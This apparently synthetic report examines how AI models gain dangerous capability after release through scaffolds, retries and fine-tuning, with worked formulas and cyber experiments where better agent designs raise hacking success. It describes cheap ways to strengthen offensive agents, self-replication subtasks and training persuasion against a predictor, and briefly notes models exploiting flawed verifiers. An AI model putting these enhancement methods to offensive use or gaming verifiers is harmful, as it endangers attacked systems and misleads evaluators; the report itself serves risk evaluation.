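# How much AI models gain after release from scaffolding and fine-tuning, compared across cyber, autonomy, biology and persuasion

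## What can change after a model is released, and how the gain is measured

An AI model such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers set during training. After training, the developer releases the model either as an online service or, for an open-weight model, as a file that anyone can download and train further. A post-release gain is any rise in what the model can do after release, except one that comes from replacing it with a new model. The gain can come from a better program around the model, more computing time or further training. Developers and governments do much of their testing for dangerous abilities before release, so a later gain can leave their findings out of date.

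How large such gains get, and whether they occur mainly in some risk areas, are open questions. One claim is that hacking and autonomous work gain the most, because both consist of long chains of actions that a better set-up can help with. Some experiments support this claim and others contradict it.

### What stays fixed and what does not

A fixed model is one whose weights do not change, though its prompt, tools and scaffold can. The prompt, which is the text the model receives, is the easiest to change. A user can ask for step-by-step reasoning or show a few solved examples. Tools such as a search engine or a command line let the model look things up and act. A scaffold (some sources say "harness") is the program that gives the model tools, memory, instructions and a loop in which to act. It turns a system that answers questions into an agent that carries out tasks.

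Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while it works on a task, usually counted in tokens, the pieces of text it reads or writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes serial compute, used on one long attempt, from parallel compute, used on many shorter ones. A long attempt soon exceeds the amount of text a model can take in at once. The paper's scaffold therefore uses compaction, in which the model replaces the earlier part of the text with its own summary whenever the total passes 130,000 tokens, then continues.

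When a model makes several attempts at a task, a program can also pick the most common answer, or a second model can rate the attempts. The best option is a verifier, which reliably checks whether an attempt succeeded, such as a set of tests for software. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. It overstates what a user gets if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded.

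Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on chosen data or rewards. A developer that hosts its own model can also change the weights by moving the product to a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) under the same name. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) received two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. AISI reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the newer one did better and was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks.

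| Route | Do the weights change? | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompt | No | Developer, customer, holder of open weights |
| New tools | Not usually; some methods train the model to use them | Developer, customer, holder of open weights |
| Better scaffold | No | Developer, customer, holder of open weights |
| More test-time compute | No | The same, within any limits the host sets |
| Best of several answers | No | Developer, customer, holder of open weights |
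| Fine-tuning | Yes | Developer; holder of open weights; customers where the developer sells it as a service |
| New checkpoint, same name | Yes | Developer only |

Some of the gain measured after release may reflect incomplete testing before it. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, and testers rarely finish it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute may underestimate what models can do, since it often lacks access to fine-tuning, uses less test-time compute than it could, and does not always build a special scaffold. A rise after release may therefore come from a technique that did not exist at release, or from effort that testers could have made earlier. The danger is the same either way, but only better testing before release can prevent the second kind of surprise.

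### Four risk domains and their tests

In cyber, the standard small test is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained security puzzle that the model solves by finding a hidden string. A cyber range is a harder test in which an agent must complete a long chain of steps on a simulated computer network. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and the score is the number of steps completed. The network has no defenders, and the agent starts with a foothold inside it.

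Autonomy is the ability to work for a long time without human help. Tests of autonomy include software tasks that take a skilled human an hour or more, small pieces of AI research, and self-replication, in which a model would copy itself to new machines. RepliBench, AISI's benchmark for self-replication, splits it into smaller tasks such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud provider. These tasks are simplified, and AISI warns that success on them does not guarantee success in a real setting.

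Biology tests range from written questions to laboratory work. AISI has more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on which people with doctorates or similar experience score about 38%. It also asks models to write laboratory protocols and marks them out of ten; a mark below five means an essential component is missing. The most expensive tests put novices in a laboratory, some with a model and others with only the internet, and compare how far each group gets.

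Persuasion studies use surveys to measure how much people's views change, so there is no task for the model to pass or fail. Participants state their view on a political issue, talk with a model, and then state their view again. Researchers compare the shift with that of a control group.

### Percentage points, relative gains and time horizons

Most of these tests yield a success rate, and a rise in that rate is commonly reported either in percentage points or as a relative gain. A move from 10% to 15% is a gain of five percentage points, or a relative gain of 50%. AISI's statement that the best models exceed its biology experts by up to 60% is relative. Against the experts' baseline of 38%, it implies a score of about 61%, a lead of 23 percentage points.

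Trials with people often use odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. AISI found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet. Odds 4.7 times as high would raise a success rate from 20% to 54%, or from 80% to 95%.

The time horizon replaces the score with a length of task. The non-profit METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the current procedure. Skilled people first attempt the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as the human time t rises:

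p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k · log₂(h/t)))

Here k sets how steeply the chance of success falls, and h is the 50% time horizon, since the chance is one half at t = h. The horizon measures difficulty by how long humans take to do a task, and the AI usually takes much less time. It is not a sharp cutoff between tasks a model can and cannot do. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved roughly a third of the tasks that take humans 90 minutes to 3 hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

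A model's measured time horizon depends heavily on the token limit and the choice of tasks. AISI puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's cyber horizon at 16 minutes, meaning that with 2.5 million tokens per task, it would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts that long, if they resemble those in AISI's test set. Without that token limit, AISI says, success rates are too high for it to calculate horizons. When METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the test set from 170 tasks to 228, the measured horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55% and those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, though the models had not changed.

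Equal proportional gains in time horizon are not equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data for 26 AIs and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than 2-minute tasks. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The 228 tasks did not extend far enough to measure the longest time horizons well, and METR called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used harder tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks are far longer and some are open-ended, including one in which models design evaluations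 for METR's staff to judge.

### Compute-equivalent gain

None of these units can be used to compare a better prompt for arithmetic with a better agent for programming. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made the first attempt at a common measure for such techniques. Their unit, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which training compute would have had to increase to produce the same improvement.

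To convert an improvement into compute, researchers score a model trained with compute C on a benchmark, then add the enhancement and score it again. They estimate C′, the training compute an unenhanced model of the same family would need to reach the higher score. The gain is C′/C. For example, a model with 6 billion weights produced 100 answers to each school mathematics problem, and a second model, fine-tuned to spot correct solutions, picked one. Together they beat a model with 175 billion weights that had no such help. The larger model took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain is at least 26.

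Davidson and colleagues sorted the techniques into five types. The table gives one example of each, with its one-time cost as a share of the original training cost and its running cost as a multiple of the normal running cost.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and calendar | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1× |
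| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10× |
| Scaffolding | An agent that searches a tree of possible actions | over 10 on short programming problems | none | about 80× |
| Choice of solution | A trained rater picks from 100 answers | over 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200× |
| Data | Fine-tuning on puzzles the model wrote and a computer checked | over 22 on coding | 0.04% | 1× |

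Epoch AI's summary under the same title is remembered for reporting gains worth 5 to 20 times the training compute at less than 1% of the cost. That cost covers only the one-time training. Running the model can cost a hundred times more than normal, or higher still, which would make a mass-market product unviable but might not deter someone who needs a single success.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no experiments and relied on other people's published results, which may favour benchmarks that make a new technique look good. They also acknowledge a more serious problem, which is that the ratio becomes very large when extra training compute barely raises the score. Google's Minerva, for example, was a language model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific text, and it took a majority vote over its answers. Using one method, they estimated the gain from those two steps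 at 1,200,000 on a hard mathematics benchmark and 6 on an easier one.

The measure can be meaningless for agents. A scaffold lets a model run code and browse the web, which a bare model cannot do at any size, so there is no C′ to estimate. This problem is greatest in cyber and autonomy, where scaffolds matter most. The survey also did not measure gains on tests of dangerous ability. A follow-up, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, describes the existing data as insufficient and calls for direct work on such tests.

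The figures are also dated, because they describe what the techniques of 2020 to 2023 added to models such as GPT-3 and PaLM. Developers have since trained step-by-step reasoning into their models before release. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* put the gain from that change at very roughly tenfold on mathematics and science questions, with hardly any benefit on a test of creative writing. Models are now released with some of what customers once had to add with a prompt, so the range of 5 to 20 is not a forecast for a model released in 2026.

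### One improvement in several units

A hypothetical agent has a time horizon of one hour, and its success rate falls with task length along the curve given above, with k = 0.5. Rewriting its scaffold raises the horizon to four hours. Three testers measure the change, each using tasks of a different length.

| Human time per task | Success before | Success after | Gain in points | Relative gain |
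|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 95% | 98% | 3 | 3% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 73% | 23 | 46% |
| 64 hours | 4.7% | 11.9% | 7 | about 150% |

Every row describes the same agent with the same new scaffold. The compute-equivalent gain is even less fixed. It is 10 if the developer could have reached the four-hour horizon by training with ten times the compute, but 1,000 if its models respond poorly to extra training and would have needed a thousand times as much.

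Suppose that fine-tuning raises a chatbot's effect on political opinion from 9 points to 12. The gain is 3 points, like the top row, or 33%, which is closer to the middle row. Neither figure shows whether persuasion gained more than the agent did. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, so a small rise in score may reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Ranking raw scores across domains would therefore mean little. It is safer to compare the same model's results on the same test with and without the change, and then ask whether the difference matters in that domain. For example, an agent might now finish a cyber range that it used to abandon halfway, or novices might now complete an experiment that they used to fail.

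The warning interval is the time between a visible sign of danger and the point when the danger can no longer be contained. A post-release gain can shorten this interval because people already have the model when its ability grows.

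## Why some kinds of task should gain more than others

Several mechanisms could make models gain more after release at hacking and autonomous work than at biology or persuasion. Some concern the task, such as whether an agent can check that it has succeeded. Others lie outside the model, such as a novice's skill in the laboratory or the money an attacker hopes to make. These mechanisms do not all favour the same domains.

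### Retries and the checks they depend on

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts are independent, a model that solves a task on 5% of attempts has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of solving it at least once in 20 attempts, with no change to its weights.

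Repeated attempts help less when tasks differ in difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. Given the model's actual success rate on each problem, the expected figure is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, and retries add little on those.

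Repeated attempts also help only if the correct one can be identified. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), one Llama model attempted each MATH problem up to 10,000 times. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when a majority vote or a rating model had to pick the answer, the largest improvement over that range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. In software repair, by contrast, a program's own tests can check each attempt. On a set of real software faults, another model went from solving 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

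Some of those repairs may be wrong even though they passed the tests. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, cites an audit of a larger version of the same benchmark, in which 31% of the repairs counted as successful passed only because the tests were too weak.

Iyengar derives the effect of an unreliable verifier. Let the verifier accept a correct answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. Each attempt then has a chance a = τp of being correct and accepted, and a chance s = τp + f(1 − p) of being accepted at all. If a program submits one of the accepted answers at random, its chance of being right after N attempts is:

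S_N = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted answers that are correct. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. The success rate cannot exceed a/s, however many attempts the model makes. The table applies the formula to a model with p = 0.05 and a verifier that never rejects a correct answer.

| Wrong answers the verifier accepts | Success after 20 attempts | Limit with unlimited attempts |
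|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 100% |
| 5% | 45% | 51% |
| 20% | 21% | 21% |

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) that weaker models produce more wrong programs that pass standard coding tests. The highest accuracy they can reach through retries is therefore lower, and sometimes no number of retries lets a weak model match one attempt by a strong one. If submitting a wrong answer also carries a penalty, the best number of attempts is often below ten and can be zero, even when computing is free.

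By this argument, retries should help most in cyber. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that a hacker usually knows when an attack has worked, because it opens a system or reveals hidden data. Software tasks with thorough tests give almost as clear a signal. The only sure way to check a laboratory protocol is to carry it out, and the effect of a persuasive message can be measured only with a noisy survey.

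### Whether the agent gets another attempt

A perfect check is of little use to an agent that has only one chance, so Wei and colleagues distinguish non-stateful from stateful environments. In a non-stateful environment, the attacker can restore the starting conditions or work on identical copies. For example, someone looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer can run it thousands of times. In a stateful environment, earlier actions have lasting effects. A login page may lock the account after several wrong passwords, or a website may block an address that sent a suspicious query.

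Wei and colleagues set k, the number of attempts, to 1 for stateful environments, which reduces pass@k to p, the chance of success on a single attempt. The attacker must then raise p before the attack begins. One way is to study the target, build a copy of it and practise on the copy, which makes part of the problem resettable. This takes more work than retrying, because the attacker has to collect practice tasks, improve the agent and test whether the changes helped.

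Setting k = 1 is too strict for some crimes. An attacker who will accept any victim can try once against each of 20 companies, and the retry formula then applies across the companies. The formula overstates the attacker's chances if the companies share defences or warn one another. The one-shot limit should therefore matter most when the attacker has a particular, well-defended target. AISI's cyber range has no defenders, so scores on it are weak evidence of how much this limit reduces the gain.

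Other tasks also differ in whether a failed attempt can be undone or repeated. A coding agent can restore an earlier version of a program, but an agent that has sent a payment may not be able to get it back. A listener will remember a bad argument. A laboratory can repeat an experiment, but this takes more materials and time.

### Long chains of steps

If a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any failure ruins the whole task, then the chance of completing it is p^n. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 adds only five percentage points to the success rate on a one-step task, but it raises success from 43% to 66% over 8 steps and from 3% to 19% over 32 steps, the length of AISI's simulated corporate attack. A small improvement in a scaffold could therefore produce a nearly sixfold gain on a long task and be barely visible on a short one.

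Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to give the number of steps H that a model completes with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. With 95% accuracy per step, the same chance of success extends to about 14 steps, and with 99% to about 69. At high accuracy, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can handle. Sinha and colleagues state that the derivation assumes that steps are independent, that accuracy is constant, and that the model doesn't correct its mistakes.

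Whether real agents behave like this is disputed. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that each agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of human working time, so that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. This model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve. Ord took this fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many parts which must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A more flexible curve suggested that an agent's failure rate falls as it works, which would make success on very long tasks more likely than a constant rate implies.

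That evidence is weaker than it looks, because Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the falling rate could come entirely from differences between tasks. Suppose each task has a constant failure rate per minute, but the rate is higher for some tasks than for others. The long tasks that an agent completes will mostly be the easy ones, so its failure rate will appear to fall with length even though it is constant within each task.

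Zhao then tested the same steps in tasks of different lengths. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight reasoning model, worked through a chain of simple arithmetic in which each result fed into the next. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task stopped there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. In a later experiment, most of the loss was traced to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A model from another family also did worse on the same steps when they were part of a longer task.

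Sinha and colleagues also found that mistakes in earlier steps can cause mistakes in later ones. When they planted wrong answers in the record of a model's earlier work, the model made more mistakes afterwards. Models that reason step by step before answering did not show this effect.

Both results suggest that a scaffold could raise p itself, by dividing a long job into short ones and removing text that the model no longer needs. But according to *The Horizon Gap*, scaffolds that split tasks in more elaborate ways can make results worse.

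Repairing errors could matter even more than avoiding them. Suppose an agent notices a share d of its failed steps and retries each one once, with the same chance of success. Its success rate per step then rises from p to p + (1 − p)dp. With p = 0.90 and 32 steps, an agent that notices none of its errors completes 3% of tasks, one that notices half completes 16%, and one that notices all of them completes 72%.

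Agents have become better at adapting to their mistakes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of the paper that introduced the time horizon, compares failed runs by older and newer models. The older models tended to repeat the failed action, while the newer ones adapted but still struggled in settings without clear feedback. *The Horizon Gap* similarly describes models often failing to improve their reasoning when they rely only on their own judgement, and doing better with an outside check.

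In the survey, independent errors are "a useful null model", but some failures do not look independent. Agents running a simulated vending-machine business made a profit in most runs, but occasionally fell into a destructive loop and rarely recovered. A scaffold that detected such loops might help a lot in those few runs and hardly at all in the rest.

The chain argument therefore implies larger gains in cyber and software, where tasks are long and a failed command often returns an error message that the agent can act on. On a long task with poor feedback, an agent has fewer chances to recover from its mistakes.

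### Missing access and outside bottlenecks

A tool helps most when the model can work out what to do but has no means of doing it. A model may be able to write the right attack command and still score zero on a cyber range if it has no command line to run it on. If q is the chance that the model picks the right action, giving it the tool raises success from zero to about q. This gain happens only once, so a model released with a command line and a browser already has most of it.

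The gains can also be narrow. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions improved its results on tests of instruction following as much as increasing its training compute more than 3,900 times, but gave no improvement on many other language tests. They note that many enhancements work only on sufficiently large models, as one would expect if a tool cannot make up for missing knowledge. A model can already try to persuade someone through conversation alone, so access to tools should matter less for persuasion, although a search engine could supply facts.

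In biology the missing access is partly physical. If a novice can carry out a correct protocol only 10% of the time, improving the model's protocols from 50% correct to 90% would raise overall success only from 5% to 9%. Experiments also take time. Twenty consecutive attempts at a three-week experiment take more than a year, while a program might test 20 versions of an attack in an afternoon. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* says progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one because iteration is faster.

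A listener's resistance could limit persuasion in a similar way. Someone with a settled view on abortion may barely change it, however good the argument is.

Models can partly ease these bottlenecks. A model that can look at a photograph of a failed experiment and explain the mistake improves the novice's skill as well as the instructions. Davidson and colleagues mention connecting a model to robotic equipment that synthesises chemicals, which would replace some of the manual work. Measuring how much these bottlenecks limit gains requires trials with real people and equipment.

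### Incentives and the developer's own training

Post-release gains also depend on whether anyone is willing to pay for them. Wei and colleagues note that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, brings attackers more than a billion dollars a year, while companies offer rewards to researchers who report flaws. Either group might find it worthwhile to spend heavily on test-time compute. Coding also has an ordinary commercial market, and attackers can reuse scaffolds that software companies built for their customers. Advertisers and political campaigns have reasons to invest in persuasion. The market for biological weapons is tiny by comparison, though drug companies may well pay for better laboratory assistants. Because many of these improvements are cheap, incentives probably affect how soon a gain arrives more than how large it can get.

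Developers have incentives too, and they act before release. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Training is easiest when:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- a check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the check closely tracks the quality of the solution;
- the check can rank solutions by how good they are.

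Capture-the-flag puzzles and programming tasks with thorough tests meet the first four conditions. A developer can therefore train on them directly, and the model may have little left to gain by the time it is released.

The retry formula shows how this headroom disappears. With 20 attempts and a perfect verifier, retries add the most percentage points when a single attempt succeeds about 15% of the time, raising success to 96%. If training has already brought a single attempt to 90%, retries can add at most 10 points. Training can also make a model's attempts more alike, which makes retries less useful. In one experiment by Wei and colleagues, further training improved single attempts but lowered pass@k at large k.

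Headroom depends on the test, however. A model that solves every puzzle in one set may fail most of a harder set, where a better scaffold could raise its score.

### Where the mechanisms disagree

When answers can be checked reliably, a model gains more from retrying after release, but developers can also train it on the task more easily before release, which can leave less to gain later. The theory does not predict which effect is larger. A model with little training in hacking should gain a great deal from a good scaffold, while one with intensive training might gain little on the same puzzles. The ranking of domains by gain could therefore change from one generation of models to the next.

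Cyber tasks also differ in how many attempts they allow. In capture-the-flag puzzles, a model can check its answer perfectly and retry without limit. A real attack on a defended company may have an equally clear check but allow only a few attempts, so a large gain on the puzzles would overstate the gain in such an attack.

Persuasion can gain from retries, although it seems to have the least to gain because feedback from people is slow and noisy. Later experiments show that a model trained to predict opinion change can stand in for a verifier. It can compare many drafts before a listener sees any of them, which also removes the problem of having only one chance to persuade that listener. Similarly, a hacker can test many attacks on a copy of a network before trying one on the real network.

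The benefit depends on how good the predictor is. Suppose that the true effects of different drafts and the predictor's scores both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.3 between them, and that the true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 20 drafts would on average be 3.7 points more persuasive than a typical one, but choosing the draft with the highest score would gain only about 0.3 of that, or 1.1 points. With 100 drafts the gain would still be only 1.5 points. Training the persuading model against the predictor might achieve more, but Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained with an imperfect verifier may learn to exploit its flaws, which here could mean writing messages that score well but don't persuade people.

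| Domain and setting | Main reasons to expect a gain | Main limits | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber puzzles and offline copies | Clear success, free retries | Developer may have trained on similar tasks | Large, unless scores are already high |
| Attacks on defended live targets | Long chains, high rewards | Few retries | Little from retries, more from better scaffolds and practice |
| Software tasks with good tests | Long chains, errors the agent can repair | Developer's own training | Large on tasks the model still fails |
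| Open-ended autonomous work | Long chains | Unclear feedback, some actions irreversible | Moderate and uneven |
| Written biology tasks | Search tools, fine-tuning | No quick check on a protocol | Moderate |
| Laboratory biology | Coaching, automation | Manual skill, slow experiments | Small until the physical limits ease |
| Persuasion | Training against a predictor of opinion change | Noisy feedback, listeners' resistance | Small from scaffolds, larger from fine-tuning |

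## Cyber experiments that change the scaffold around a fixed model

Researchers can measure what a scaffold adds in cyber by giving a fixed model the same tasks with a weaker and a stronger scaffold. In most such comparisons since 2025, the stronger scaffold raised the success rate by 10 to 50 percentage points. The larger gains often come from extra attempts or expert advice as well as a better-designed agent.

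### Two weeks of scaffold work at AISI

AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around a leading model, which it does not name. Its staff rewrote the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each task) and added material on common attack patterns. They also improved the tool the model uses to run commands and restructured the agent to handle long tasks better.

They then compared the new scaffold with AISI's previous best one. The agent attempted each task 15 times with the new scaffold and 10 times with the old one, using up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The score was the average success rate of a single attempt, so the extra attempts made the estimate more precise but did not inflate it. The success rate was nearly 10 percentage points higher with the new scaffold. Since the old scaffold had reached at least 25%, the relative gain was below 40%.

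The saving in tokens may matter more. The new scaffold reached 25% success with about 13% of the tokens the old one needed, so someone who pays by the token could attempt nearly eight tasks for the former price of one, with the same chance of success on each.

It is unclear how far the gain would carry over to other tasks. According to the main text of AISI's report, the gain was measured on the "development set", which usually means the tasks engineers use to try out their changes. But according to the chart's caption, the two weeks of experiments used a separate set. If AISI tuned and tested the agent on the same tasks, some of the gain may be specific to them. AISI credits better access to tools, but it changed the prompt and the agent's structure at the same time and did not publish how much each change contributed.

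Even so, the starting point was the best scaffold a team of professional testers had, and two weeks is a short time. A developer that tests a model with one reasonable scaffold before release could easily miss a gain of this size.

### Improving an agent for less than $36

Wei and colleagues, at Princeton and two other institutions, studied how much an attacker could improve an agent without a stronger model, web search or human advice. They ran Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight programming model, in a scaffold that New York University researchers had built for capture-the-flag tasks. They removed the tool that let the agent give up.

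The researchers used three sets of tasks. InterCode CTF has 100 puzzles from a contest for high-school students. The researchers dropped 10 that no longer worked, then used 54 for practice and 36 for testing. NYU CTF has 200 puzzles from a university's annual competition, and Cybench has 40 from four other competitions.

The table shows the five routes to improvement and what each costs on InterCode, where the budget was eight hours on one H100 data-centre chip. At cloud prices, this was less than $36 for the whole test set, or under a dollar per task.

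| Route | What changes | Use of the 8 GPU-hours | Available if the attacker has only one attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Nothing; the agent starts again | Up to 33 attempts per task | No |
| Longer attempts | The agent may take more than 20 actions | 2.5 hours at 40 actions | Yes |
| Prompt refinement | After a failure, the model writes advice for its next attempt | Up to 15 attempts per task | No |
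| Self-training | The model is fine-tuned on its own successes | 7.1 hours | Yes |
| Workflow refinement | The model redesigns the agent's sequence of steps | About 2 hours per redesign, plus 1.3 for the final test | Yes |

The baseline, a single attempt of up to 20 actions, had an average success rate of 0.58. Within the budget, prompt refinement improved on this the most, by more than 40%, to at least 0.81. It also did better than simply repeating the attempt. In prompt refinement, the model responded to each failure by writing down one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try, and these notes went into its next prompt.

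A single attempt leaves no room for prompt refinement or repetition. Allowing more actions within that attempt raised the success rate up to about 40 actions, but not beyond. In longer attempts, the agent often got stuck repeating one command.

Workflow refinement found better designs, although the same model acted as both designer and agent. But scores varied widely from one redesign to the next, because the only guidance was a noisy average over the practice tasks. The budget also allows only about three redesigns. Wei and colleagues conclude that an attacker with little computing power gains mainly where retries are possible.

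Self-training changes the model itself rather than its scaffold. The model first solved practice tasks in 33 runs. Fine-tuning it on those runs for five passes raised its success on the test tasks at every number of attempts measured. The gain took notably little data, but the practice and test tasks came from the same contest.

### What the 40% figure measures

The 40% comparison uses a single attempt as its baseline, while prompt refinement had up to 15 attempts, with a perfect check after each. Anyone able to reset the target would retry even without refining the prompt. A fairer baseline is therefore to repeat the original prompt on the same budget, and only the improvement over that is due to better prompts.

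Retries could produce a gain of this size without any change to the model or the prompt. Suppose an agent always solves 40% of the tasks, never solves 15%, and has a 40% chance on each attempt at the remaining 45%. Its average for a single attempt is 0.58, the same as the baseline. After 15 attempts at each task, it would have solved about 85% of them, a relative gain of 47%.

The test was also small, with only 36 tasks, so a rise from 0.58 to 0.81 means solving about 29 tasks instead of 21. Wei and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals from the variation between attempts at these same tasks, so the intervals do not measure how much the result would change with different tasks. Repeated attempts and longer attempts both helped on all three task sets, but the 40% comparison uses only the school-level set.

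Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and a current model would probably solve most school-level puzzles at the first attempt, leaving much less to gain. But the ban on outside help makes the experiment conservative, because a real attacker could connect the agent to the web, read its failed runs and correct the prompt by hand, or spend far more than $36. The experiment shows that a weak agent can improve for little money when it can check its answers and try again, but it doesn't give a percentage that would apply to a model released in 2026.

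### Comparisons with newer models

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, built a scaffold called PentestGPT v2. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission in order to find its weaknesses. They started from GPT-5.2 with a plain command line and a simple prompt, then added three parts one after another:

- a tool layer, with 38 security tools in a standard format and a searchable library of documentation;
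- a planner, which estimates how hard each line of attack will be and drops those that look hopeless;
- a memory that stores what the agent has found outside the text the model is reading.

The success rate rose from 54% to 85% on 104 web-security puzzles. The agent took over four machines instead of two on a simulated corporate network of five.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report an even larger gain in *DoGNAVY-Exploit*. They ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, in three scaffolds. The simplest was a loop of reasoning and acting, and the next was OpenCode, a general coding agent. The third, their own, runs a team of OpenCode agents. It divides an attack into stages, gives each agent expert notes for its stage, tries up to three approaches at once and keeps a shared record of what has failed.

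They used Cybench and CVE-Bench, which contains 40 real flaws in web applications. In its "zero-day" version the agent must find the flaw itself, while in the "one-day" version it receives a description of it. Their scaffold solved 13 more zero-day tasks than OpenCode did. All three scaffolds had eight hours per task, but a team of agents working in parallel can use more compute in that time than a single agent.

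*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) changed the scaffold much less. Models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and received the fix for each flaw as a clue. The benchmark grades progress in five tiers, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. A flaw counts towards a tier if any of three runs reached that tier. In the coached version, the model kept the same tools but received automatic reminders to submit partial work, consolidate its progress after three-quarters of its turns, and carry on if it stopped early.

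| Source and model | Test | Weaker scaffold | Stronger scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | 104 web puzzles | 54% | 85% |
| Deng and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Network of 5 machines | 2 taken over | 4 taken over |
| Wang and colleagues, GLM-5.2 | Cybench | 82.5% (basic), 87.5% (OpenCode) | 97.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, GLM-5.2 | CVE-Bench, zero-day | 50% (basic), 65% (OpenCode) | 97.5% |
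| Wang and colleagues, GLM-5.2 | CVE-Bench, one-day | 85% (basic), 87.5% (OpenCode) | 100% |
| Lee and Brumley, GPT-5.5 | 41 browser flaws, middle tier | 13 flaws | 22 flaws (coached) |
| Lee and Brumley, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 browser flaws, middle tier | 16 flaws | 8 flaws (coached) |

The last row shows that a scaffold change can also reduce performance. Coaching made Gemini worse at the three lowest tiers, although part of the loss may be due to connection failures, which ended about three times as many of its runs early. Lee and Brumley conclude that changing the model in an agent requires changing the coaching too.

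GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, reached the middle tier on 20 flaws, at about $10 per run instead of $51, and the top tier on one. Claude Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 18 flaws without coaching, so on this test a better model improved results far more than a better scaffold did.

A team of agents can also improve results by checking its own work. *When LLMs Team Up* (2026) compares a single GPT-5 agent with a team in which one member tests the others' ideas and reports failures back. The team's success rate was 0.28 to 0.40 higher, depending on the puzzle category. Single agents often began with a plausible plan but could not repair it without an outside check.

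### Whether the gain shrinks as models improve

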